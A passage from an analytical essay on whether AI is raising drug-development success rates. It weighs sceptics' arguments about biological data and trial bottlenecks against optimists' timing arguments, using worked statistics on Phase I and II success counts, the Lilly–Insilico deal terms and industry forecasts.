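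The 7% figure is also too low for the industry as a whole, since most candidates never reach the expensive final trials. In the example above, laboratory and animal work is 28% of all spending, including spending on failures. If AI made that work free, the same budget would pay for 39% more candidates and, if the extra candidates were as good as the rest, lead to 39% more approvals. That would be a large gain, but it is an upper limit.

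More attempts at the same target are worth less than they seem. If each of three drugs had an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 66%. But drugs aimed at the same target share its weaknesses. Suppose there is a 40% chance that acting on the target helps patients at all, and a well-made molecule works 75% of the time if it does. One drug still has a 30% chance (0.40 × 0.75). With three drugs,

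Chance that at least one works = 0.40 × (1 − 0.25³) = 39%

A thousand drugs aimed at the same target could not raise the chance of success above 40%. Extra attempts help a lot if the problem was the molecule, but hardly at all if it was the target. Trying many targets avoids this limit, but each new target needs its own trial in patients.

### Why more biological data may not help

Sceptics doubt that collecting more data will be enough to make up for the shortage of biological understanding, because results in biology depend heavily on conditions. A compound's effect in one type of cell at one concentration may be a poor guide to its effect in a patient. Even two laboratories running what looks like the same experiment can get materially different results because of details that neither thought important. Pooling their results gives a bigger dataset, but it may combine numbers that only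 look comparable.

Predicting protein structures was, by comparison, unusually well suited to AI. Models could learn from structures that laboratories had determined over decades, and proteins fold in much the same way across very distant species, so data from one species help with another. The brain diseases where progress has been slowest are much more specific to humans, and the most relevant measurements are expensive and ethically difficult to obtain.

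Bender has been making this case for years. Bender and Cortes-Ciriano (2021) argued in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, an earlier paper with almost the same title, that where data are scarce, researchers should not separate them from the hypothesis and method they belong to. In the abstract for a talk at a University of Bucharest research institute (ICUB, 2024), Bender blamed the field's limited progress on reductionist thinking and a lack of relevant data. He added that biological information behaves very differently from chemical information, which affects how far researchers can rely on predictive models when making decisions.

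Scannell's term for the missing quality is predictive validity, meaning how well a laboratory measurement predicts the result that matters in people. A standard statistical formula shows why collecting more of the same data runs out of value:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variation in readings that is real rather than noise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a test's true readings have a correlation of 0.30 with benefit in patients, and half the variation in its readings is noise. A single reading then has a correlation of about 0.21 with benefit. Averaging ten readings raises it to 0.29, and further repeats cannot raise it above 0.30. A different test with a true correlation of 0.60 and just as much noise would reach 0.42 with one reading. Shaywitz describes highly reproducible data from a poor test as characterising the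 wrong thing with greater precision. AI can combine several weak tests to outperform each one alone, but only if their errors differ.

A dataset's size can also hide gaps in what it covers. Koller notes that a dataset of hundreds of millions of single cells may cover only a few interventions in a few kinds of cell. Adding another hundred million cells under the same conditions gives little information about a different dose or disease.

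A study of bitter taste, in the supplement to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, shows how a model can pick up a misleading pattern. Researchers broke the structures of bitter and non-bitter compounds into small chemical features and ranked the features by how well they separated the two groups. The highest-ranked features were parts of sugar rings. Many of the bitter compounds were natural products, which often have sugars attached, so the sugar was partly a marker of where the compound came from. More compounds from the same sources would have made the pattern look stronger. Some sugars do bind to bitter-taste receptors, but sugar cannot explain the bitterness of natural products in general.

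A chemist would notice that mistake quickly. Chemists also tend to make variants of compounds that have already worked, which creates biases that are often harder to spot.

Derek Lowe, a drug-discovery chemist who writes a blog for Science, went further than the paper in one respect. In a response quoted by Primack and Rychlewski, he wrote that researchers don't know how biological data can be cleaned up and categorised for machine learning, and that "we don't even know if it can be." If Lowe is right, the problem is worse than a shortage of money or effort, though he has not shown that the task is impossible.

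Axios printed replies from two investors. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners, the more hopeful of the two, said that cellular and population data would eventually let AI disrupt the industry. Others have also called for much larger datasets. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital feared that AI's uses in drug development would be "surface level", helping with tasks such as medical writing but not with the costly work of setting up and running large trials.

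The better reply to Lowe is that nobody needs to understand all of biology to make a medicine. Koller proposes models of particular diseases, built on measurements of how human cells and tissues respond when researchers interfere with them. Shaywitz adds that even an unexplained pattern can be useful if it reliably predicts what happens in patients. Human genetics is the best existing example. People born with an altered version of a gene provide evidence, from humans rather than from a dish, of what a drug acting on the same target might do. The higher success rate of genetically supported drugs shows that better evidence about targets can reduce failure, though most of the credit for that goes to genetics. AI may find more such evidence or interpret it better, but it would then rely on the kind of data the sceptics ask for.

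Such shortcuts take a long time to establish. Shaywitz worked on biomarkers at Merck nearly two decades ago and remembers that teams wanted a lot of validation before they would stop or redirect a programme because of one. Persuading a regulator to accept a biomarker in place of a clinical result was even harder. To show that an early signal predicts a later outcome, researchers have to observe both, and AI cannot shorten that wait when a disease progresses slowly.

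Companies also have a weak incentive to validate tests, because a validated test may help their rivals just as much, whereas a company can patent a molecule and keep most of the profit. Bender and colleagues therefore suggest that any single organisation may lack the capacity or incentive to build the right datasets. Shaywitz thinks disease foundations, public funders and industry consortia could pay for some of the work.

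### What Ricks said about chatbots and biology

Lilly's chief executive, David Ricks, is often quoted in support of the sceptics. He said on Derek Thompson's podcast Plain English that AI models were "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry questions. In March 2026, *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) contrasted this remark with very large promises from the technology industry, such as the claim by Oracle's Larry Ellison that the Stargate computing project could lead to a cancer vaccine designed within 48 hours.

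Ricks was describing what happens when someone simply puts a scientific question to a general model. He said such models learned from human language and not from "the language of chemistry, physics, and biology". He still sees a role for AI in drug discovery. Lilly uses AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and Ricks wants many more narrow models like it, each built for one prediction problem.

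His remark is therefore weaker evidence for the sceptics than the headline suggests. It may also soon be out of date, because general models change within months and can now work with specialised software. LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026), an essay by an experienced drug developer, points to new protein-design systems and increasingly capable coding agents. It treats it as settled that AI can help drug discovery, but asks whether anyone understands why drugs fail well enough to know where AI can help.

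Ricks's own remedy also faces the data problem, because a narrow model needs many relevant examples and a quick, reliable way to score its answers. Researchers had both for protein structure, but they have very few examples for predicting whether a new target will help people with Alzheimer's disease, and each answer takes years to get. Ricks described humanity as "like a toddler in the language of biology", so he seems to accept this.

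### More candidates for the same trials

Bruce Booth, a biotech venture capitalist, describes himself as a believer in AI for biology. But in an October 2026 essay, he argued that AI's success at making molecules would produce so many new drug candidates that the industry's productivity would get worse for three to five years before it improved. The chemist and writer David Pearlman summarised the argument in *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (2026).

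Booth argues that AI models work best on targets and types of molecule that researchers already know well, and that their predictions are poor for others. AI also lets a small team do design work that once needed a large one, so many more teams can make a drug against the same few popular targets. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the top eight. Those programmes compete for safety-testing facilities, manufacturing development and, above all, patients. Many will produce drugs no better than the existing treatment.

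Other counts also show many drugs crowding around the same targets. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is biopharma doing enough to advance novel targets* (2026) found that 37 targets, about 2% of those under active research, each had at least 50 drugs aimed at them. These drugs made up about a quarter of the whole pipeline. liangchang's *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology* reports more than 300 clinical programmes for CD19, a protein on certain immune cells.

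Companies were copying each other long before they had AI, and L.E.K. attributes the crowding to the high scientific risk of new targets. Investors also play a part. Biotechs often need to sell their drugs to large companies, so they work on the targets those companies already want. The Century of Biology points out that this habit led most biotechs to miss the new obesity drugs, probably the biggest product opportunity in the industry's history. Cheaper molecular design could in principle make it affordable to try unfamiliar targets, but the saving is small compared with the cost of a Phase II failure, so companies still have an incentive to choose proven ones.

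The number of patients available for trials limits the benefit of having more drug candidates. Suppose 3,000 people with a disease join trials each year and a Phase II trial needs 150. There is room for 20 trials, and at a 30% success rate six drugs succeed. If AI doubles the number of candidates to 40, half of them have to wait, and six still succeed. The extra candidates help only if the company can tell which 20 are better. If laboratory tests could pick a group with a 40% success rate, eight would succeed. This again depends on predictive validity, because a test that poorly predicts results in patients will pick little better than chance.

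Booth's argument makes success rates harder to interpret. Known targets carry less risk, so AI-discovered drugs aimed at them should pass Phase II more often than drugs aimed at new ones, even if AI has contributed nothing to the understanding of disease. Some of those drugs may then fail commercially against rivals. Pearlman takes the Phase II success rate of about 40% in an early, small count as a sign that the bottleneck has not moved, but the choice of targets could have raised or lowered that figure.

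Trial capacity can change. Ruxandra Teslo, who works on clinical-trial policy, blames much of the delay on regulation and the laborious work of running trials, and argues in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (2026) that spending billions on faster laboratory research won't fix it. George Yancopoulos, a co-founder of the drugmaker Regeneron, has said that a trial cost about $10,000 per patient when the company began in 1988 and can now cost as much as $500,000. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* also describes clinical development as the constraint, though Formation has a financial interest in this view because it makes its money from developing drugs more efficiently.

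Cheaper trials would let companies test more of the new candidates, and might eventually improve success rates as well. According to Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, small early studies in people produce the human data that AI needs to design better drugs, so making those studies easier to run would help. Good laboratory models are not always enough to get a drug tested. Strong models exist for osteoporosis, for example, but Asimov Press notes that the cost of large trials still deters investment.

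Booth accepts that patients may benefit from the glut even while investors do badly on average. The best of 100 rival drugs against a proven target could be safer or easier to take than the first to reach the market.

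## The view that better trial results are a matter of time

Koller, like Booth, is a critic who expects AI to help eventually. She compared the industry's new molecules to keys for the wrong locks, but she also writes that she fully expects AI to transform human health. The optimists differ from these critics mainly in thinking that much of the change has already happened. They think the tools are now good enough to make better drugs, and that trial results will improve once those drugs have had time to reach patients.

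### Why the first wave disappointed

Najat Khan of Recursion says the first AI drug companies did poorly because they lacked experienced drug hunters (scientists with a record of turning ideas into medicines), data were scarce, and computing was expensive. Khan says all three are changing.

Computing is the easiest part of Khan's case to check. Salian's *CEOs of NVIDIA and Lilly Share ‘Blueprint for What Is Possible’* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an investor conference in January 2026 that AI had advanced a million times in ten years. Although that is a vendor's boast, computing power clearly no longer holds back most large drugmakers. Expertise takes longer to acquire. In The Irish Times' *Eli Lilly deploys weight-loss cash on ‘App Store’ for scientists* (2026), investment analyst Kevin Gade thinks AI will have to "apprentice under successful scientists" for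 a long time to work. Data are the weakest part of Khan's case, because Koller thinks most of the data that matter don't exist yet.

Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, expects AI to change everything from early discovery to manufacturing. This forecast is so broad that it is already partly true, as Lilly's factories show, and it doesn't include any specific improvement in trials.

### How long a new tool takes to show up in trials

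The optimists' main argument is that a company finds out whether a drug works years after choosing the molecule, so the trial results in any given year reflect much older methods.

In *Sources & Evidence*, Deep Phenotype's companion to her August 2026 essay, Koller illustrates the length of the delay with a hypothetical example, using stage lengths from a well-known 2010 model of drug development. In the example, a company starts designing a drug in January 2023 with the AI tools of the time and takes 18 months to design it.

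| Stage | Length | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the molecule | 18 months | July 2024 |
| Safety work before human testing | 12 months | July 2025 |
| Phase I | 18 months | January 2027 |
| Phase II | 30 months | July 2029 |
| Phase III | 30 months | January 2032 |
| Filing, review and launch | 18 months | July 2033 |

In December 2026 this drug would still be in Phase I. The first serious evidence on whether the tools of 2023 produce effective drugs would arrive in mid-2029. On the same schedule, a drug that finished Phase II in December 2026 would date from mid-2020, a year before Google DeepMind published the version of AlphaFold that made protein-structure prediction routine. Some drugs move faster, particularly if the Phase II trial is small, but the typical delay is long enough that current trial results are a poor guide to how well current tools work.

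The argument is sound, but it only removes a piece of evidence against the new tools without providing any in their favour. It also applies to good results, because a success in 2026 is as little evidence about the current tools as a failure is. The argument can be reused indefinitely. When trial results for drugs created in 2023 come out in 2029, anyone disappointed by them will be able to say truthfully that the tools used to make those drugs are obsolete.

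History gives the optimists some support. Solow made his complaint about computers in 1987, and American productivity growth did pick up in the second half of the 1990s. Shaywitz and Subha Madhavan of Pfizer have argued that a new technology usually pays off only after an organisation changes how it works, which would explain such a delay. But this can't easily explain disappointing results from genomics or robotic screening, since drugmakers have had decades to adapt to both.

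### How much faster AI makes drug design

The evidence that AI shortens the design stage is fairly good, although most of it comes from the companies themselves. Recursion took 18 months over this stage for a cancer drug, compared with an industry average of about four years, but that is a single case. Insilico Medicine, an AI-native biotech based in Hong Kong and Massachusetts, has a longer record. According to *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI*, it went from identifying a target to having a molecule ready for safety testing in about 18 months, and kept up that pace across more than 20 programmes between 2021 and 2024.

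Insilico uses two main tools. PandaOmics searches biological datasets, papers, patents and grant applications, and ranks possible targets by relevance to the disease, suitability for a drug and novelty. Chemistry42 then runs about 30 generative models in parallel to generate structures optimised for binding, toxicity, solubility and other properties. Scientists refine the results over several rounds.

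In each programme, Insilico made and tested about 60 to 200 molecules to find one candidate. Conventional teams often screen between 200,000 and a million existing compounds, then make and test hundreds more. Including the screened compounds exaggerates the difference, because robots can screen ready-made compounds quickly. A fairer comparison counts only the molecules that chemists had to make, and conventional teams probably make a few times as many of those as Insilico.

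The time saving is also uncertain. *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI* compares Insilico's 18 months with a typical five to six years, while Recursion's baseline is four years, and the two may be measured from different starting points. Nobody has run the same programme with and without AI. A company can also finish sooner by settling for a weaker drug candidate, which only later testing would reveal.

A large percentage cut in design time shortens the whole process by a much smaller percentage. If designing the molecule took four years instead of 18 months, the schedule in the table would run to 13 years, so saving those 30 months cuts the total by 19%.

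Koller has estimated what AI could save in the nine years after design, which she divides as follows:

- 54 months of treating patients and waiting for the outcome
- 26 months of running the trials, including opening sites, finding patients and cleaning data
- 16 months of regulatory review
- 12 months of safety work before human testing.

She assumes that AI could remove 40–60% of the time spent running trials and 10–25% of the early safety work, but none of the rest. That would save 12 to 19 months, or 11–17%. With the 30 months saved by faster design, the total would fall from 13 years to between nine and nine and a half.

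Rau hopes to go further and cut ten years to five. He told Fierce Pharma that the savings would come from better patient enrolment and manufacturing, among other things. But by Koller's figures, observing patients and regulatory review alone take almost six years. Lilly could reach five years only by also shortening one of those stages, for example with an early measurement that regulators accepted in place of the final outcome, or by choosing diseases in which a drug's effect appears quickly.

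Optimists can answer that faster design also lets companies learn sooner. The conventional schedule takes nine years from the start of design to the end of Phase II, and the faster one takes six and a half. Over 20 years, a team could complete three rounds instead of two and apply the lessons of each to the next.

### OpenAI's protein designs

The tools are still improving rapidly. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins using reasoning and code, with specialised biology models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates (*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*). About 11% of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*. Ricks's remark that general models are poor at biology now looks dated, at least for this kind of task.

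An 11% success rate is very useful in a laboratory. If every design had that chance of binding, a team would need to make only 26 proteins for a 95% chance that at least one binds. At a rate of one in a thousand, it would need to make about 3,000.

Benefit to patients is still a long way off, because binding is only one of the things a drug has to do. A protein can bind to its target without changing what the target does, and the immune system may attack the protein as foreign. A design that gets past such problems and enters Phase I still has about an 8% chance of approval, on the round numbers used earlier, unless AI has improved something besides binding. If a company turned one of the November designs into a candidate within 18 months, Phase II results would arrive in about May 2033.

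### The data Koller wants

In *Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands*, Koller argues against the hope that a clever enough model could find cures in what scientists already know. She says the published literature can't contain every cure because nobody has measured most of the relevant biology. But she thinks people can generate the missing data, so her argument fits the optimists' view as well as the sceptics'.

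She mainly wants perturbation data, which researchers collect by deliberately changing something in a cell and recording the response. A protein that is unusually common in patients' diseased tissue might be driving the disease, or it might be a result of it, in which case blocking it would achieve nothing. Measuring more patients would only confirm that the protein and the disease occur together. To find out which causes which, researchers can switch off the protein's gene in human cells and see whether the cells recover. DeepTech深科技's *机器学习先驱Daphne Koller警告：AI制药不是魔法棒，下一代药物发现还缺1000倍数据* (2026) reports that insitro once dropped a target its AI had ranked highly because the supporting data did not show causation.

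Koller estimates that biology has about a thousandth of the data it needs. Humans have about 19,400 protein-coding genes, and one atlas distinguishes 475 types of cell. Switching off each gene in each type would take

19,400 × 475 ≈ 9.2 million experiments

Against that, she counts about 10,000 perturbations already done. Testing genes in pairs would raise the requirement by another factor of nearly 10,000.

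The thousandfold gap may be too large, because the 9.2 million includes every combination of gene and cell type, whereas the 10,000 includes each perturbation only once, however many cell types researchers tried it in. Deep Phenotype itself describes a 2026 dataset, X-Atlas/Pisces, that covers the genome in 16 cellular contexts. If researchers tested every gene in all 16, the dataset holds about 310,000 combinations, and the gap is about thirtyfold. Koller could fairly reply that most existing data come from laboratory cell lines, which are often poor stand-ins for cells in a patient, and that her 9.2 million leaves out dose, timing and the state of the disease.

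The timetable depends heavily on the size of the gap. In 2022 the largest such screen covered about 9,900 genes in two cell lines, or at most 20,000 combinations, so the biggest dataset has roughly doubled every year since. If that continued, it would close a thirtyfold gap in about 2031 and a thousandfold gap in about 2036. A drug designed with the complete data would then take another six and a half years to finish Phase II, in about 2038 or 2043. These dates are a crude extrapolation from two datasets, and Koller doesn't give them. She thinks a model of one disease could be useful long before anyone has mapped every cell.

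Koller's essay opened a new publication from her company, insitro. The announcement of that publication, *Introducing Deep Phenotype*, also promotes the company's AI platforms. In October 2026 pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development* reported a $1.5 billion partnership between insitro and AstraZeneca. Yet eight years after its founding, insitro has not begun its first human trial. Koller chose not to buy a drug that was further along, because its success would have shown nothing about insitro's own methods. That choice has slowed the company, but it will also make its first results unusually informative. If insitro began Phase I in early 2027 and each stage took the average time, it would have its first Phase II result in early 2031.

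### Shaywitz's conditions

Shaywitz helped write the sceptical paper led by Bender, but his own August 2026 assessment is more hopeful, and he calls the present "the end of the beginning". He thinks AI does well when there are enough relevant observations, the goal is clear, and feedback is fast, cheap and trustworthy. Protein structure prediction met these conditions, as do parts of molecular design. Better measurement could make more problems suitable for AI. For example, if a blood test reliably showed after three months what a trial now takes two years to show, researchers could complete eight rounds of testing in the time one takes now.

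On this view, better trial results depend on someone building and validating the measurements, and stronger models alone won't be enough. This position is more useful than the simple timing argument because outsiders can check the work along the way. Shaywitz also suggests asking whether a model changes which experiment a team runs, which compound it advances or which weak programme it stops. A company could publish a record of those changes years before its Phase II results, though it would still need the results to show that the changed decisions were better.

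### Why Lilly is investing anyway

Lilly's current success is a reason to spend heavily on drug discovery, even though Rau says the benefits of AI so far lie elsewhere. Rau told Fierce Pharma that the industry has huge peaks and deep troughs that last decades, and that escaping this cycle was probably his greatest long-term concern. Lilly depends heavily on tirzepatide, whose patents will eventually expire. A company that wants new medicines in the mid-2030s has to start on them now, before anyone can know whether AI has improved their chances of success.

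Rau also expects AI to become much more capable. At the launch of the LillyPod supercomputer, he said the speed of progress made him wonder "how long we're going to be able to beat the machines". In Fortune's *Why Big Pharma is teaming up with AI giants to speed up* (2025), he said Lilly would like a world-changing molecule in another six months, but accepted that science takes time. Later, at the LillyPod launch, he called the idea of discovering new medicines in three months "particularly damaging and destructive".

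LillyPod contains 1,016 of Nvidia's processors. Thomas Fuchs, Lilly's chief AI officer, said the company needs hundreds of them to find one antibody that binds to a target. He also said Lilly can train its models on decades of its own unpublished failures, which most rivals lack. The scientific literature mostly records experiments that worked, and a model needs examples of both successes and failures to learn the difference. Lilly cautioned in *Lilly partners with NVIDIA to build the industry's most powerful AI supercomputer* (2025) that the benefits were not guaranteed.

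The laboratory that Lilly and Nvidia announced in January 2026 is meant to produce more data. According to Nvidia, it will link automated experiments to AI models around the clock. A model proposes an experiment, the laboratory runs it, and the result improves the model before the next round, with scientists overseeing the process. Ricks hopes to turn the discovery of each small molecule from "a work of art" into an engineering problem. The loop should work well for properties that a laboratory can measure in days. It can't include patients' responses, so it could become very good at optimising properties that don't help patients.

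Salian reports that Nvidia is sharing the cost of up to $1 billion. Even if Lilly paid the full $1 billion over the five years, it would spend $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its 2025 revenue.

Lilly also gathers data from other companies through a programme called TuneLab, which lets them use models trained on Lilly's data if they contribute data of their own. A small biotech can use models that it could not have afforded to develop, and Lilly can train its models on molecules that its own chemists didn't make. This helps with the shortage of data that Khan described, though mostly with data on how molecules behave and much less with data on the causes of disease.

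### What the $2.75 billion deal commits Lilly to

Lilly's largest reported AI deal is with Insilico. In March 2026, Lilly agreed to pay $115 million upfront for exclusive worldwide rights to certain oral drugs not yet tested in humans, and for joint research on other programmes. Fierce Biotech's *Lilly further embraces Insilico’s AI tech, inking R&D collab worth up to* puts the total at up to $2.75 billion, plus possible royalties on sales. The companies had signed a software licence in 2023 and a partnership worth $100 million in November 2025.

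The upfront payment is about 4% of the headline figure. The other $2.635 billion is in milestone payments, which Lilly owes only if the drugs pass certain stages of development, win approval or sell well. The subtitle of *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI* wrongly states that Lilly "gave" Insilico $2.75 billion, although the article itself describes the terms correctly.

The companies have not published a breakdown of the milestones, according to BioSpace's *Lilly Doubles Down on Insilico’s AI Medicines, Bets up to $2.75B*. A hypothetical breakdown shows how little of the money Lilly might expect to pay. This example assumes that every drug enters Phase I, success rates match the round numbers used earlier, and half of the approved drugs reach their sales targets.

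| Milestone | Maximum payment | Chance of paying | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase II begins | $35m | 50% | $17.5m |
| Phase III begins | $200m | 15% | $30m |
| Approval | $400m | 8.1% | $32.4m |
| Sales targets met | $2,000m | 4.05% | $81m |
| Total | $2,635m | | $161m |

Lilly's average cost, including the upfront payment, would be $276 million, a tenth of the headline figure. Many of the payments would also be due years from now, and the largest would be for drugs that were already earning money.

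The deal is therefore good evidence that Lilly values Insilico's molecules at $115 million or more. That sum is less than Lilly's revenue for one day in 2025. The deal is much weaker evidence that Lilly expects AI-discovered drugs to succeed more often. Drugmakers buy conventional early-stage drugs on similar terms, because milestone payments make the seller share the risk of failure.

### What the optimists have predicted, and by when

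Proponents of the timing argument can always point to newer tools, so it can be tested only if someone attaches a date to it. Rau has come closest to doing so. In October 2025, he expected AI to produce benefits for medicines in the 2030s at the earliest (Buntz, 2025, *Lilly says it's building pharma's most powerful AI supercomputer with Nvidia*), and he later gave Forbes an estimate of the mid-2030s or beyond.

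Others have predicted larger changes but been less specific about when they will come. According to Lichtenberg (2026), *Inside Big Pharma and VC's big bet on AI*, Demis Hassabis, who founded the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, wants a process that generates "dozens of drugs each year". Isomorphic had no drug in clinical trials as of January 2026. Fiona Marshall, who runs biomedical research at Novartis, told Fortune that AI could eventually take five years off discovery, but that no algorithm could bypass safety trials in people. Koller said in 2024 that, after living through several AI bubbles, she was reluctant to predict what would happen within five years.

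In one of the clearest dated forecasts, Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis and a board member of the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI will not cure cancer within a decade (קאהאן, 2026, *מנכ"ל ענקית התרופות מצנן את ההתלהבות*). He thinks people understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body.

| Who | Prediction | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Rau | Medicines from Lilly's current AI discovery work reach the market | Mid-2030s or later |
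| Rau | A new drug takes five years instead of ten | No date |
| Bourla | AI changes everything from early discovery to manufacturing | No date |
| Hassabis | Dozens of new drugs a year | No date |
| Marshall | Discovery takes five years less | "Eventually" |
| Koller | AI transforms human health | "Eventually" |
| Booth | The industry's productivity gets worse, then improves | Improvement from 2029–2031 |
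| Narasimhan | AI has not cured cancer | 2036 |

None of them predicts a trial success rate. Rau could be right about the mid-2030s even if AI-discovered drugs failed as often as other drugs, since some would still reach the market.

A testable version of this view might be that 40% of the AI-discovered drugs whose design began in 2023 or 2024 will pass Phase II, compared with Chancellor's figure of 28% for the industry. Researchers would need results from about 115 drugs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. If 30 drugs a year finished Phase II from mid-2029, researchers would have enough results by about the middle of 2033.

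Results for individual drugs will come sooner. Recursion plans to start a Phase III trial of its drug for an inherited bowel disease in the second half of 2027 (Griffith, 2026, *Recursion Secures FDA Alignment on Phase 3 Design for AI-Discovered FAP Drug*). At average speed, the trial would produce results in the first half of 2030 and, if they were good, the drug would be on sale by the end of 2031.

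## Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

Sceptics and optimists agree that AI helps companies find molecules. Sceptics expect those molecules to do well in Phase I but no better than usual in Phase II, while optimists expect Phase II results to improve too once drugs made with current tools get there. Most of the evidence so far comes from two counts. In both, AI-discovered drugs had a Phase I success rate well above the industry's but showed no clear gain in Phase II.

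### The 2024 count

Jayatunga and colleagues published the first count in the journal Drug Discovery Today in June 2024. It came from the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG). BCG's *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, by Meier, Markey and van Langen, introduces it as a first analysis of the pipelines of AI-native biotechs.

Jayatunga's group reviewed the pipelines of more than 100 such companies and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* (Lopes, Coletti and colleagues, 2025). Of the 24 that had completed Phase I, 21 (87.5%) succeeded. Of the ten with Phase II results, four succeeded. About half the studies were in cancer.

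The count used a broad definition of "AI-discovered" that included small molecules, biologics and vaccines that AI helped create, drugs aimed at targets that AI identified, and existing drugs that AI matched to a new disease. These repurposed drugs dominated the pipeline before 2020 but had shrunk to about 15% of it by 2023, according to *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development*.

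That shift affects the Phase II figure most. Koller used stage lengths that add up to four years for Phases I and II, so a drug that had finished both by the end of 2023 probably entered trials around 2020 or earlier. The ten drugs with Phase II results may therefore include many old compounds tested for new uses, and they provide little evidence about molecules that AI designed from scratch.

The comparison also depends on which meaning of "success" each count uses. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* recounts that the Japanese-developed compound DSP-1181 had a favourable safety profile in Phase I, but its developer dropped it anyway. It arguably met the trial's goals, but it would be a failure in most of the industry's figures, which require a drug to move on to Phase II. If the 2024 count only required drugs to meet their trial's goals, its success rate would look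 high next to those figures even if the drugs were no better.

This could account for some of the gap but probably not all of it. To bring 21 out of 24 down to the usual Phase I average of around 52%, eight or nine of the 21 successful drugs would have to have stopped after passing.

### PitchBook's figures come from the same ten drugs

A second set of numbers began to circulate in December 2025. In *2026 Healthcare Outlook*, a report from the investment-data company PitchBook, Wright, DeGagne and colleagues (2025) predicted that AI could raise the likelihood of approval from 7.9% to 17.7%, partly by raising the Phase II success rate from 29% to 40%.

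Wright and colleagues cite Jayatunga's paper for the 40%, so it is not new evidence. They mention the "limited sample of just 10 trials". The 29% comes from a different source, the trade association BIO's average for 2011 to 2020. In their text, they also describe 40% as in line with historical averages, but in their table they treat it as an improvement of more than a third.

In the trade press, BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* then removed the ambiguity by crediting the figures to "PitchBook's early analysis". It reported that 40% "still tops" the industry average of 29%. A reader who knew about the 2024 paper could easily mistake this for a second study with a better result.

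Whether 40% is good depends on the baseline. Chancellor's figure for Phase II is 28%, and *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) cites an FDA page that gives about 33%. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the historical average at about 40%, which would mean no gain. The lower figures have better support, so 40% is probably a little above average, but it represents only four drugs out of ten.

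Multiplying PitchBook's rates one step at a time shows how much depends on them.

| Rates used | Likelihood of approval |
|---|---|
| BIO's averages: 52%, 29%, 58% and 91% | 8.0% |
| Phase I raised to 80% | 12.2% |
| Phase II also raised to 40% | 16.9% |
| Phase III also raised to 60%, and review to 92% | 17.7% |

(PitchBook prints the first figure as 7.9%, presumably because it started from unrounded rates.)

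Nearly half the predicted rise comes from Phase II. If one of the four successful drugs had failed, the Phase II rate would have been 30% and the final estimate 13.2%. One more success would have raised the final estimate to 22.1%. No trial results from AI-discovered drugs support the small gains predicted in Phase III and at review.

Wright and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the data justify the valuations of AI-native drug companies, which are about twice those of their peers. BCG's own forecast is a little more restrained. According to Santoro, it uses the historical success rate for Phase III and puts the likelihood of approval at 9–18%, up from 5–10%.

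### How much 24 drugs and ten drugs can tell

A 95% interval gives the range of true success rates that fit reasonably well with an observed result. The simplest textbook formula breaks down with so few drugs. For 21 out of 24, it gives an upper limit above 100%. The Wilson formula copes better:

Interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of drugs and z is 1.96.

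| Phase | Result | 95% interval | Chance of doing at least this well at BIO's average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 (87.5%) | 69–96% | About 1 in 3,500 |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 (40%) | 17–69% | About 1 in 3 |

Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the Phase I result. The comparison rate could be wrong, since published averages for Phase I range from about 40% to 65%, but even at 65% a group of 24 ordinary drugs would do this well only about one time in 75. The FDA page gives the highest baseline, 70%, and at that rate the chance is still about one in 24.

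The interval for Phase II runs from well below the usual success rate to double it. If Phase I success were 80% and the later stages stayed at BIO's averages, a Phase II rate in that interval would put the likelihood of approval between 7% and 29%. The low end is slightly worse than the industry's record without AI.

AI had not solved the problem of efficacy for the ten drugs in this count. If AI had raised the Phase II success rate to 80%, the chance of four or fewer successes out of ten would be less than one in a hundred.

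To find out whether the true rate is 40% and not 29%, researchers would need far more results. They usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there. With the baseline treated as known,

Drugs needed = [(1.96 × √(0.29 × 0.71) + 0.84 × √(0.40 × 0.60)) ÷ (0.40 − 0.29)]² ≈ 140

This is more than the 115 needed with Chancellor's 28% as the baseline, because the gap is a percentage point smaller. Even if all 75 compounds in the 2024 count had finished Phase II, researchers would have had little more than half the results they needed. If they measured the baseline from a comparison group instead of taking it as known, they would need about 290 drugs in each group.

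### IQVIA's comparison with similar companies

The IQVIA Institute's 2026 report has the better design because the programmes it compares are somewhat alike. It compares AI-enabled programmes at emerging biopharma companies, IQVIA's category for small drug firms, with programmes without AI at companies of the same segment and size. Roland, a research director at IQVIA, gives the results.

- In Phase I, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded over the most recent three years, which Roland calls a substantial advantage.
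- In Phase II, they did about as well as the programmes without AI.
- In Phase III, there were too few results to analyse.

This is mostly new evidence. The 2024 count stopped in December 2023, and the latest three years in a report on 2025 are presumably 2023 to 2025, so the overlap should be modest. IQVIA also checked that AI had played a part in each programme rather than relying on companies' own descriptions. Its figure of 75% is lower than the earlier count's 87.5% but well within that count's interval.

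Neither Roland nor the free summary from the IQVIA Institute gives the success rate of the comparison group or the number of programmes in the AI group, and both numbers are important. IQVIA sells the full report under licence.

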